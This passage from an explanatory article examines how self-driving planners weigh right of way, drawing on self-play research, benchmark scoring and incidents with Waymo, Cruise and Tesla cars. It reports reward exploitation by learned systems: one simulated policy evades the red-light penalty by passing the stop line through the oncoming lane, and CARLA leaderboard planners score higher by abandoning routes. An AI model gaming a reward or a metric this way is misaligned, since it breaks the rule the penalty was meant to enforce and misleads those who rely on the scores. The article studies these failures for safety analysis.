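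The red-light penalty can be compared with delay, because the learning algorithm discounts later rewards by 0.1% for every step of 0.3 seconds. If a car has one goal left, worth 1, a penalty of α is as bad as a delay of

t = 0.3 × ln(1 − α) / ln(0.999) seconds,

which is 32 seconds for an α of 0.1 and 208 seconds for an α of 0.5. A car with a low α therefore gains by running a long red light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues dealt with this by limiting red lights to ten seconds during training. With one goal left and no risk of a crash, about 3% of cars would gain by running a ten-second light, and 18% would gain by running a one-minute light. If four goals lie close together ahead, the figures are 13% and 73%, because waiting postpones all four. The trained cars still waited at much longer lights in the benchmarks. Shortening the wait serves the same purpose as raising k above the longest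 delay that a hand-written planner can register.

Gigaflow also drew the durations of each light's phases independently, so a car with a green light could not infer that the cross traffic had red. The penalty gave cars a reason to stop at red, but they still had reason to be careful at green. Gigaflow's lights were therefore not the kind of shared signal that Aumann described. If the signals in Pal and colleagues' simulations helped cars coordinate, this may explain why obeying lights emerged there without a penalty but needed one in Gigaflow.

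The coefficients vary between cars, and each car's policy receives its own coefficients as an input but can't observe those of other cars. A designer can therefore make the finished car less willing to run red lights by changing that input, without retraining, as long as the new value lies in the range used in training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made up to 5% of cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments, so the policy had practice with drivers who don't yield and priority holders that suddenly stop.

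### Whose convention the copies learn

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested whether cars trained through self-play follow right-of-way laws. They trained two policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put one in a real car. Their reward penalizes running red lights but not crossing stop lines, because the map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs and they didn't want the car to stop at a yield sign when nobody was coming.

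They built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if both kept their speed. Both cars ran the more capable of the two policies, and they never collided. But the side-road car yielded, as it should, in only 41% of the scenes, and the main-road car gave way in the other 59%. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the cars, the outcome changed in just one scene. The cars evidently had a reliable way to decide who went first, perhaps based on position and speed, but it made almost no use of the stop line.

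This fits the crossing game, whose two orderly outcomes are equally good under a reward that counts only collisions and progress. Copies that learn together can use any difference they can both observe to decide who goes first, and the reward doesn't favor the painted line over other differences.

A person on the main road will not share this convention. In many of those scenes, the trained car would pull out of the side road as if the other driver were going to brake. The mismatch can also cause standstills. In CARLA, where the surrounding cars do not run the policy, the trained car sometimes moved out to pass a vehicle while another came towards it, and both cars braked and stayed stopped. These standoffs, together with cases in which the trained car stopped halfway through a tight turn, blocked it in 17% of test runs.

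The same policy treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When pedestrians were already crossing, it stopped in front of the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove past behind them in 71% and cut in front of them in 15%. The pedestrians in training followed fixed paths and never reacted to a car, so steering behind them was safe, but a real pedestrian might stop or step back.

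Even where the reward included a penalty, the policy sometimes broke the rule without incurring it. The red-light penalty applied when a car crossed a stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The car could therefore move into the oncoming lane, pass the line and drive through on red without penalty. The researchers reviewed 110 red-light violations in CARLA, and about 16% were of this kind. Most of the rest arose because CARLA also counts a violation when a car has crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction as the light turns red. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

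A penalty for failing to yield is harder to write. The researchers say they have no general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded at a stop line, which is again the problem of computing R(m). A simulator could still penalize A only for the delay it causes, as suggested earlier, by running the same moment twice, once with A held back. That would take a lot of compute at the scale of self-play, and the result of the rerun would depend on how the other simulated cars react.

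Sisask and colleagues' networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, trained on far less driving, and scored much worse on the benchmarks. Larger networks and longer training would probably reduce crashes, but they seem less likely to change who goes first, since more training makes the cars better at whatever convention they already share.

### Adding a little human driving

Another remedy is to show the cars how people drive. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a network, the "anchor", to imitate recorded human drivers. They then trained a policy by self-play with a simple reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The learning algorithm minimised

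L = L_RL + λ × KL(anchor ‖ policy),

where L_RL is the usual loss for reinforcement learning, and KL measures how far the policy's choice of actions departs from the anchor's in the same situation. The weight λ sets how strongly the anchor pulls. There is no rule about priority in this formula, and any knowledge of priority has to come from the recorded drivers.

The researchers tested each policy in 10,000 recorded scenes not used in training. In one test, copies of the policy drove all the cars. In another, the policy drove one car while the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

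| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions with replayed people | Of those, at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Plus 10 minutes of human driving | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Plus 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Plus 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Plus 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Imitation only, 52 days | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Anchoring self-play to half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. The remaining collisions were also milder, with 2% changing a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, compared with 23% under self-play alone. The researchers report that in their videos, the anchored cars kept larger gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded more at intersections. They also took an average of 64 steps to reach the goal instead of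 38.

Thirty minutes of driving amounts to about 200 nine-second scenes, few of which can have included a disputed junction. The cars therefore probably learned a human pace from the anchor more than they learned priority rules. A slower car has more time to see what others are doing, and will often yield without representing any duty to do so. The replay test also favours caution. A recorded driver who went first will go first again, whatever the policy does, so pushing in causes a crash. If the policy waits when it has priority, nobody honks or takes its turn. The collision rates are therefore weak evidence of whether the anchored cars are too hesitant, although nearly all the cars reached their goals.

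Cornelisse and colleagues found a higher at-fault rate, 2.1% to 2.8%, in the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, partly because some replayed cars cut in with almost no warning. *SPACeR* (2025) describes a related method in which a large model of human driving provides a human-like reward signal. Both methods address the concern that policies that maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

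Self-play is also used to train planners that drive from images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), planners that see only simulated camera images learn to imitate a teacher policy modelled on Gigaflow's. One of them outscored every other planner in the comparison without supervision from human trajectories. A planner trained this way will probably also learn whatever convention the teacher settled on while driving with copies of itself.

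### Penalties in benchmark scores

Benchmark scores also include penalties, which influence which planners developers keep and improve. Different benchmarks can create conflicting incentives. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, whereas nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, has no red-light penalty, discourages hard braking and strongly rewards progress. A planner tuned to nuPlan could therefore score higher by running a red light.

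Under the penalties on CARLA's public leaderboard, a planner can score higher by abandoning a route than by continuing. Its score on a route is the percentage of the route it completes multiplied by an infraction factor, which starts at 1. In older versions of the leaderboard, each infraction multiplied this factor by a fixed number. *TransFuser* (2022) lists 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light.

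Suppose that a planner runs red lights at an even rate of five per full route. If it stops after a fraction x of the route, it scores

S(x) = 100 × x × 0.7^(5x).

The score rises at first because the planner gains distance, then falls because each further infraction reduces the whole score. It peaks at 20.6 when the planner has covered x = 1 / (5 × ln(1/0.7)), or 56% of the route, and drops to 16.8 if the planner finishes. With this multiplier, stopping early raises the score of any planner that would commit more than 2.8 infractions on the whole route.

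CARLA announced that leaderboard participants had found it best to end the simulation after a certain part of the route instead of trying to finish. It replaced the scoring formula in version 2.1 (March 2025). *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) gives the same explanation and notes that no planner had scored more than 6.8 out of 100 on version 2.0. Infractions were so frequent that stopping early was an easy way to improve a score.

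CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the new factor as

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type.

| Infraction | Coefficient | Score on a finished route after one |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.70 | 59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.60 | 63 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 71 |
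| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 71 |
| Taking more than four minutes over a blocked scenario | 0.40 | 71 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | up to 0.40 per quarter of the route | 71 or more |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80 |

Running a single red light lowers the score by almost as much as before, but repeated infractions lower it much less. In the example, the planner now scores 100x / (1 + 2x), which always rises with x. Stopping at 56% gives 26.4 and finishing gives 33.3. The score rises with x for any coefficient, provided that infractions accrue evenly.

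The new score can still favour stopping before a difficult final junction over crossing it badly, if the danger is concentrated near the end of the route. A planner that has driven 80% of a route perfectly and expects to run a red light in the remainder scores 80 if it stops and 71 if it goes on. A car that stands still for three minutes has its route shut down, but the criteria list no deduction for this beyond the missing distance.

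Sisask and colleagues found that a weaker planner can outscore a stronger one without deliberately exploiting the formula. On one set of CARLA routes, their weaker policy completed 52% of the distance and scored 27, while their stronger policy completed 80% and scored 17. The stronger policy scored lower because it had more opportunities to break rules and also ran more red lights per kilometre. Most of the red-light violations they reviewed for that policy came from the difference in definitions described earlier.

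The coefficients also penalize overcaution. A four-minute standstill in a blocked scenario counts as much as running a red light and more than running a stop sign. The list covers emergency vehicles, red lights and stop signs, but it has no coefficient for taking another driver's turn at a yield sign or an unmarked junction when the two cars don't collide. Auditing a reward function is meant to reveal this kind of omission.

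### Testing the signs one by one

Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) built *TrafficSignBench*, a benchmark that directly measures whether planners obey traffic signs. They wrote automatic checkers for 34 signs, placed the signs on fragments of real Moscow maps and designed scenes in which a planner has to change its behaviour to obey. In the yielding scenes, for example, the simulator releases a convoy on the main road just as the tested car approaches. The 5,800 test scenes cover 29 scenario types, six of which concern priority. A planner passes a scene only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

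The researchers tested 17 planners. Eight were standard planners with no access to the traffic rules. Of these, five were versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead, two were trained by reinforcement learning, and one, PlanT-2, was trained by imitation. Another eight, called "experts", were copies of the same planners with the rules built in as constraints on their actions, such as braking hard before a stop line. The last was PlanT-2 after further training.

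| Planner | Passed, priority scenes | Passed, all types | Reached destination | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, default version | 14.6% | 7.2% | 66.4% | 21.0% |
| IDM, four variants | 17.4–18.6% | 8.8–9.0% | 51.0–52.3% | 19.2–20.2% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 3.0% | 3.2% | 67.9% | 27.5% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 2.0% | 2.9% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| PlanT-2 (imitation) | 5.8% | 5.9% | 56.1% | 43.3% |
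| PlanT-2, fine-tuned | 57.2% | 72.3% | 74.8% | 12.0% |
| CaRL expert | 80.6% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 13.0% |
| PlanT-2 expert | 82.6% | 67.3% | 70.7% | 28.5% |

The standard planners' scores of 2.9% to 9.0% make them look worse than they are, because they were not told what the signs required, and in the scenes about routes the forbidden road was the shortest way to the destination. Still, the results suggest that ordinary benchmarks can miss failures to obey signs. *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 on nuPlan, close to the 93.8 of Gigaflow's policy, after training on a thousandth of the data. In Smirnova and colleagues' test, CaRL had the best conventional driving score of the eight standard planners but passed the fewest scenes. Its training rewarded completing the route. The results of the competition in China, described earlier, suggest the same problem with benchmarks.

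The researchers fine-tuned PlanT-2 on example drives instead of penalizing violations. They ran all eight experts on the training scenes, kept only the drives that obeyed the sign and reached the destination, and selected up to two of the best per scene by speed and comfort. They then trained the planner to imitate about 29,000 of these drives, with the signs added to its input. Because they applied the rules when choosing examples, they never had to decide how many seconds of delay should count as much as one violation.

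The planner learned to rely on the signs. When its input showed them only as anonymous roadside objects, its pass rate on priority scenes fell from 55.5% to 12.6%. Sisask and colleagues' policy, whose reward had no term for stop lines, hardly changed when the stop lines were removed. Evidently, a network that receives signs as input also needs something in training that makes it use them.

The fine-tuned planner still scored lowest on priority, at 57.2%, compared with 96.2% for speed limits and 90.8% for obstacles. The experts, which had the rule built in, did better but failed 17% to 32% of the priority scenes.

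### Obeying the sign but not arriving

Across all 5,800 scenes, the fine-tuned planner broke the sign in 198 (3.4%). In another 1,430 (24.7%), it obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination. These include runs in which the car obeyed the sign and then crashed or left the road, so they are not evidence that following the rules left the car stuck. For one sign that restricts the direction of travel, the planner complied every time but arrived in only 36.0% of scenes. It collided in 37.5% and drove off the road in 28.5%, enough to account for nearly all the failures. Over the whole test, 12.0% of runs had a collision, so crashes could explain up to about half of the missed destinations.

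Each of the eight rule-following experts reached its destination more often than the standard planner it was built from, by 8 to 15 percentage points, and collided less often. Fine-tuning raised PlanT-2's arrival rate from 56.1% to 74.8%. Obeying the rules helped the cars reach their destinations in these scenes, probably because ignoring a sign often led them into a convoy or an obstacle. However, it also slowed them. PlanT-2's efficiency score, which reflects how fast it drives, fell from 208 to 100.

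The figures for priority alone are less clear. Even if all 198 violations occurred in the 1,200 test scenes covering the six priority types, the planner obeyed the sign in 83.5% of those scenes. But in the baseline run for the sign-removal test, which used 120 of them, it obeyed in only 71.4%. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because the gap is too large to attribute confidently to chance. By the larger count, at least 26% of priority runs obeyed the sign without arriving and at most 17% broke it. By the smaller one, about 16% obeyed without arriving and 29% broke it. Whether the planner's main fault at junctions is failing to yield or failing to finish depends on which count is right.

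The scenes also leave out the situations where a right-of-way penalty would be most likely to leave a car stuck. The convoy on the main road eventually passes, so a planner that waits for it gets its turn. The benchmark tests one rule at a time and covers only rules attached to signs, which excludes priority to the right at an unmarked junction and the four-car deadlock. Testing whether compliance leaves a car stuck would require scenes in which the priority holder has broken down or waves the car through, and a record of how long the car then waits.

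## How the failures show on public roads

Companies that run driverless cars don't publish their utility functions, so regulators, passengers and other drivers have to judge the weight given to right of way by how the cars behave. A car may take another road user's turn, follow the rule in a way that gets somebody hurt, or keep waiting when nobody benefits.

### What to measure

| Failure | What an observer sees | What to measure |
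|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rule | The car enters the conflict zone and makes a priority holder brake or swerve | Braking forced on the priority holder, time between the two vehicles in the zone, violations per encounter |
| Keeping the rule dangerously | The car brakes hard without need, or stops inside a junction | Hard braking and rear-end crashes per million miles, stops inside junctions |
| Keeping the rule pointlessly | The car stands still when waved on or when the junction is empty, and blocks others | Length of stops, time the zone stays free while the car waits, requests for remote help and the time to answer them |

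Traffic engineers often measure how close two vehicles came to colliding by the post-encroachment time, the interval between the first vehicle leaving the conflict zone and the second arriving. In the earlier example, A needed 2.9 seconds to pull out and clear the zone. If B was 60 metres away and travelling at 10 metres a second when A set off, the interval is 3.1 seconds. If B was 35 metres away, it is 0.6 seconds. The measure can miss violations when the other driver brakes to avoid a collision. If B is 20 metres away and its driver brakes almost to a standstill, B may reach the zone three seconds after A has left, an interval that could also result from A respecting B's priority. An observer therefore also needs to know who had priority and how hard that driver braked.

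A car that brakes needlessly hard risks being hit from behind, and the law usually blames the driver who ran into it. The share of a fleet's crashes that are rear-end is a useful warning of such braking, but it can mislead. If a fleet has ten rear-end crashes every year and cuts its other crashes from ten to two, the rear-end share rises from 50% to 83%, although the cars brake as before. Comparing the fleet's rear-end crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers on the same streets avoids this problem.

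Long stops are easier to count than brief hesitations. California defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help, according to a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission by Waymo (2026), the largest US robotaxi company. A car that hesitated for 20 seconds at every yield sign would therefore not be counted, however many drivers it held up.

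Estimating the rate of a rare violation requires counting encounters as well as failures. If a car fails with probability p each time it meets a stopped school bus, the chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its cars fail less than once in 1,000 encounters.

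None of these measures identifies the cause. A car that goes out of turn may have missed the sign, misjudged the other vehicle, applied the wrong rule, followed bad advice from a remote operator or put too little weight on yielding. Recall reports and investigations sometimes identify the cause.

### Standoffs at four-way stops

In the best-known early failure, a Google car couldn't get through a four-way stop during a 2009 test, the *New York Times* reported in September 2015. Its software waited for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward. The fault was in Google's encoding of the rule, which treated a full stop as the sign that another driver was yielding, though many drivers never quite stop. Google later had its cars creep forward to signal that they were about to go, much as Li and colleagues' simulated cars do to break a deadlock.

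Prediction also caused trouble. In 2015 a cyclist in Austin, Texas, described meeting a Google car at a four-way stop while balancing on a bicycle without putting a foot down. Each time the bicycle rolled forward an inch, the car stopped again. By the cyclist's account, this lasted about two minutes, and the car never got past the middle of the junction.

Google reported in July 2015 that other drivers had hit its cars 14 times since 2009, 11 times from behind. Rear-end crashes may make up 79% of the total because the cars brake more than people expect, or because they spend a lot of time stopped at traffic lights and cause few other crashes. Fourteen crashes are too few to tell these explanations apart.

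### Stopping in the wrong place

On 3 June 2022 a car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, began a left turn across oncoming traffic at a green light in San Francisco. A Toyota was approaching in the right-turn lane, well above the speed limit. Cruise's software predicted that the Toyota would turn right, into the road the Cruise car was entering, and the Cruise car stopped partway through its turn. The Toyota went straight and hit it, and people in both cars needed treatment for injuries. Cruise recalled the software on 80 vehicles and gave the faulty prediction as the cause.

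The penalty for going out of turn may have been sensible in this case. The car was trying to avoid a vehicle with priority, and stopping was the wrong way to do it. This resembles the late sighting of B in the earlier example, where braking was more dangerous than clearing the junction, but here the car's mistake came from a wrong forecast rather than an excessive penalty.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation of Cruise in December 2022 after Cruise cars braked hard and other drivers hit them from behind. It closed the case in August 2024, when Cruise recalled about 1,200 vehicles for a software update.

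### Passing stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until it stops signalling. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and along its other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

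Austin's school district was recording violations with cameras on its buses. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents the district had documented and asked whether Waymo planned a recall.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed on 10 December 2025, covers 3,067 vehicles. According to the report, the software included features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. After that, a car waiting correctly for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

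Two duties to give way therefore conflicted, and the software put them in the wrong order. A new forecast can cause this failure even if the penalties stay the same. Suppose that passing a stopped bus adds a penalty of 60 seconds and holding up a priority vehicle adds 100. The car then drives on if it estimates a probability above 60% that it is holding one up. It waits if the old forecast gives 30% and goes if the new one gives 70%. If the planner had ranked stopping for the bus first, the car would have stayed in place whatever the forecast. Waymo's remedy appears to work this way, since the updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. It isn't clear from the report whether Waymo's planner uses numerical penalties, but this is the clearest documented case of a right-of-way failure caused by how a planner ordered its rules.

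Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the defect, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions. Austin's cameras kept recording violations, and the district counted five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. By late January the district's total was 23 (Education Week, 2026), and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, had opened its own inquiry.

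One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students on the other side of an undivided road on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote operator in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the car moved. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

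The car's own sensors had given it reason to stop, so its software need not have treated the answer as certain. Suppose that the car was 95% sure that the signals were active, and that operators give the wrong answer 1% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 16%.

Waiting a little longer would be well worth it at that level of doubt, because the bus will soon switch off its lights. A second operator could also check the answer. The training and supervision of these operators matter too. Markey (2026), a US senator, told NHTSA in a letter that standards and qualifications vary widely between companies.

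On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall did. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the update, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that NHTSA marked the total as confidential.

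If the regulator's count includes the 12 incidents that led to citations before the fix was complete, then more than 12 came afterwards. But a majority after the fix is weak evidence about whether the cars improved, because the defective release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the query opened almost a year after it. Thirteen later incidents would mean a weekly rate about 80% lower than before, while 60 or more would mean little improvement, after allowing for school holidays.

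Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations depend on cameras and the police, and buses don't run in the summer. Knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars have met since March would make the claim much easier to judge. The causes of the later incidents are still unknown, apart from the operator's answer on 12 January.

### Waiting at dark signals

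On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that they may go, and wait until one answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But many stood still in the road because requests arrived faster than operators could answer them.

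In its filing to the state commission, Waymo counted 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some cars were stuck in traffic rather than stopped at dark signals, but even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four signals crossed. Starting at about 5 p.m., requests for help far exceeded their usual level, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

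A small change in demand can produce a sudden failure like this. Suppose 20 operators each answer one request a minute. At 19 requests a minute they can keep up. At 25, the queue grows by five every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the latest one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. The stopped cars also hold up traffic, which can produce more requests. According to a post on the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's site, some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have to free the cars in a particular order. That is difficult if the company's software treats each car separately.

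The documented cause is therefore the remote-help system and the decision to have cars wait for it. The autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and that the problem was an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Still, the software contributed to the blockage, because requiring an answer before the car moves works like a hard constraint, and the car had no fallback for a very late answer. Waymo described the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment that it now had to adapt to a larger fleet.

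Since then, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as having a power cut. Its cars can use that information to cross with fewer requests.

### Blocking emergency crews

Some of the cars that stood still that evening were in the way of emergency vehicles, to which they owed priority. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a fifth of the reports mentioned emergency services. The city probably missed many other incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency.

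A stopped Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so the suspension did not clear the streets quickly. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews moved its cars by hand, and the city documented at least four in which crews moved driverless cars.

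The city's records don't show why each of these cars stopped, but the overloaded hotline explains why some stayed so long. At a March 2026 hearing, Waymo apologized and blamed the surge in remote-help requests, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company promised changes, but city supervisors doubted they were enough.

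A penalty for entering the conflict zone out of turn can't prevent this kind of failure, because a stationary car never enters the zone and so R(m) is 0 even with an ambulance behind it. The designer needs a separate penalty for blocking a priority vehicle. But the duty to keep out of the way also made Waymo's cars drive past school buses. The car blocks an ambulance if this penalty's weight is too low and moves when it should stay if the weight is too high. A developer who corrects one of these failures by changing a weight should therefore test for the other.

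Earlier problems with emergency vehicles had other causes. In August 2023, a Cruise car entered a San Francisco junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine that was using the oncoming lane to get past a red light. Cruise said its car had identified the fire engine but had trouble predicting its path because the fire engine was in the oncoming lane.

By July 2026 NHTSA considered the problem general. Its letter to developers described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, including cars that drove into active emergency scenes. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes the agency as calling the inability to detect and respond to such situations a "functional insufficiency". The letter mentions flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones, which suggests that the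 failures come from perception and scene understanding at least as much as from the weight the planner gives to yielding.

States and cities have started to respond. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes rules that require licences and emergency response plans. A San Francisco supervisor wants to fine companies whose cars impede emergency responders, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). A fine would change the cars' behaviour only if it led the company to change the software or hire more operators.

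### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo had been making its cars bolder while regulators complained that some cars stopped too much and others too little. In late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that passengers and other drivers had noticed quicker starts and more forceful lane changes. Waymo told the newspaper that it wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive", which it said was necessary to operate at scale in a city as busy as San Francisco. A car that gives way too readily invites others to take its turn, as an earlier section explained.

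Assertive driving can mean promptly using one's own priority or taking someone else's, and the measures above can distinguish the two. If Waymo only made its cars set off sooner when it was their turn, they would wait less, and drivers with priority over them would brake no harder than before. If Waymo lowered the penalty for going out of turn, those drivers would brake harder and more often. Waymo could test this with its recordings, since its cars' sensors track nearby vehicles.

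The recall report attributes the school bus violations to a change in prediction and the order of two rules, not to a general policy of assertiveness. Other violations have no published cause. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but couldn't issue a ticket because it had no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send the company a notice of the violation instead.

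### Tesla's software at stop signs and red lights

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software needs a human driver to supervise it, so a violation means the software made a mistake and the driver didn't correct it in time. Tesla also provides the best-documented case of a developer relaxing a rule on purpose. Its "rolling stop" function let the car pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour without stopping. The function worked only where every road at the intersection had a limit of 30 miles an hour or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

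A car that rolls through a stop sign when it detects no one nearby would hardly ever take anyone's turn, and many human drivers do the same. But the law requires a full stop partly in case the driver has overlooked someone, and that protection is lost if the car decides whether to stop using the same sensors that might miss a pedestrian. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles to remove a function that allowed rolling stops. It knew of no crashes related to the function. A second recall in 2023 covered 362,758 vehicles, for problems that included incomplete stops at stop signs and driving straight on from turn-only lanes.

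In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas. It had 58 reports of traffic violations with the cars' driving software switched on, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction against a red light, and four of these caused injuries. In other reports, cars drove into oncoming lanes or turned the wrong way. By December 2025 NHTSA had counted at least 80 violations and was asking Tesla for more information.

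Some drivers complained that the car's display had shown the wrong colour for the light, which suggests a perception failure. Others reported that the car had stopped at red and then set off before the light changed, which could come from a perception failure or a learned habit. Since 2024, Tesla has used a single neural network for city driving, which may have no separate right-of-way penalty for investigators to inspect. The investigators' opening report didn't identify a cause. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla took steps to correct the problem there, so at least some of the violations depended on the junction's layout.

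Nobody outside Tesla knows how many red lights the software has encountered, so the number of reports can't be turned into a rate or used to tell whether the software runs red lights more often than people do. The count also likely misses many violations, because drivers who intervene in time don't always file a complaint.

### Crashes at intersections compared with human drivers

In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, including at intersections specifically. The study covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For the human benchmark, they used police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive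 and for injury crashes that go unreported.

Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval, 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer intersection crashes severe enough to set off an airbag (76% to 98%). Errors in the benchmark cannot easily explain differences this large. Even if the researchers had overestimated the human crash rate by a factor of two, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 92%.

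Insurance claims show the same pattern. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with claims against human drivers, and found that Waymo had 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Liability claims are especially relevant to right of way because they concern harm for which someone holds the car's operator responsible, whereas crash counts also include crashes in which another driver hits a parked Waymo car.

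In a 2024 study in *Nature Communications*, Abdel-Aty and Ding, University of Central Florida researchers with no stake in Waymo, matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated systems against 35,133 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. The automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most situations, but about twice the odds when turning. This is weaker evidence than the comparison per mile, because the study looked only at vehicles that had crashed and combined driverless cars with driver-assistance systems that a person supervises. It is still a reason to examine left turns separately rather than rely on an average over all intersections.

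The Waymo results make it unlikely that the company's cars often injure people by taking other drivers' turns. They are less informative about the failures in this section, because none of the citations linked to the school bus defect involved a collision, and crash statistics don't include a car delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation, which found that Waymo reported that its cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, while the cars disrupted emergency crews and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

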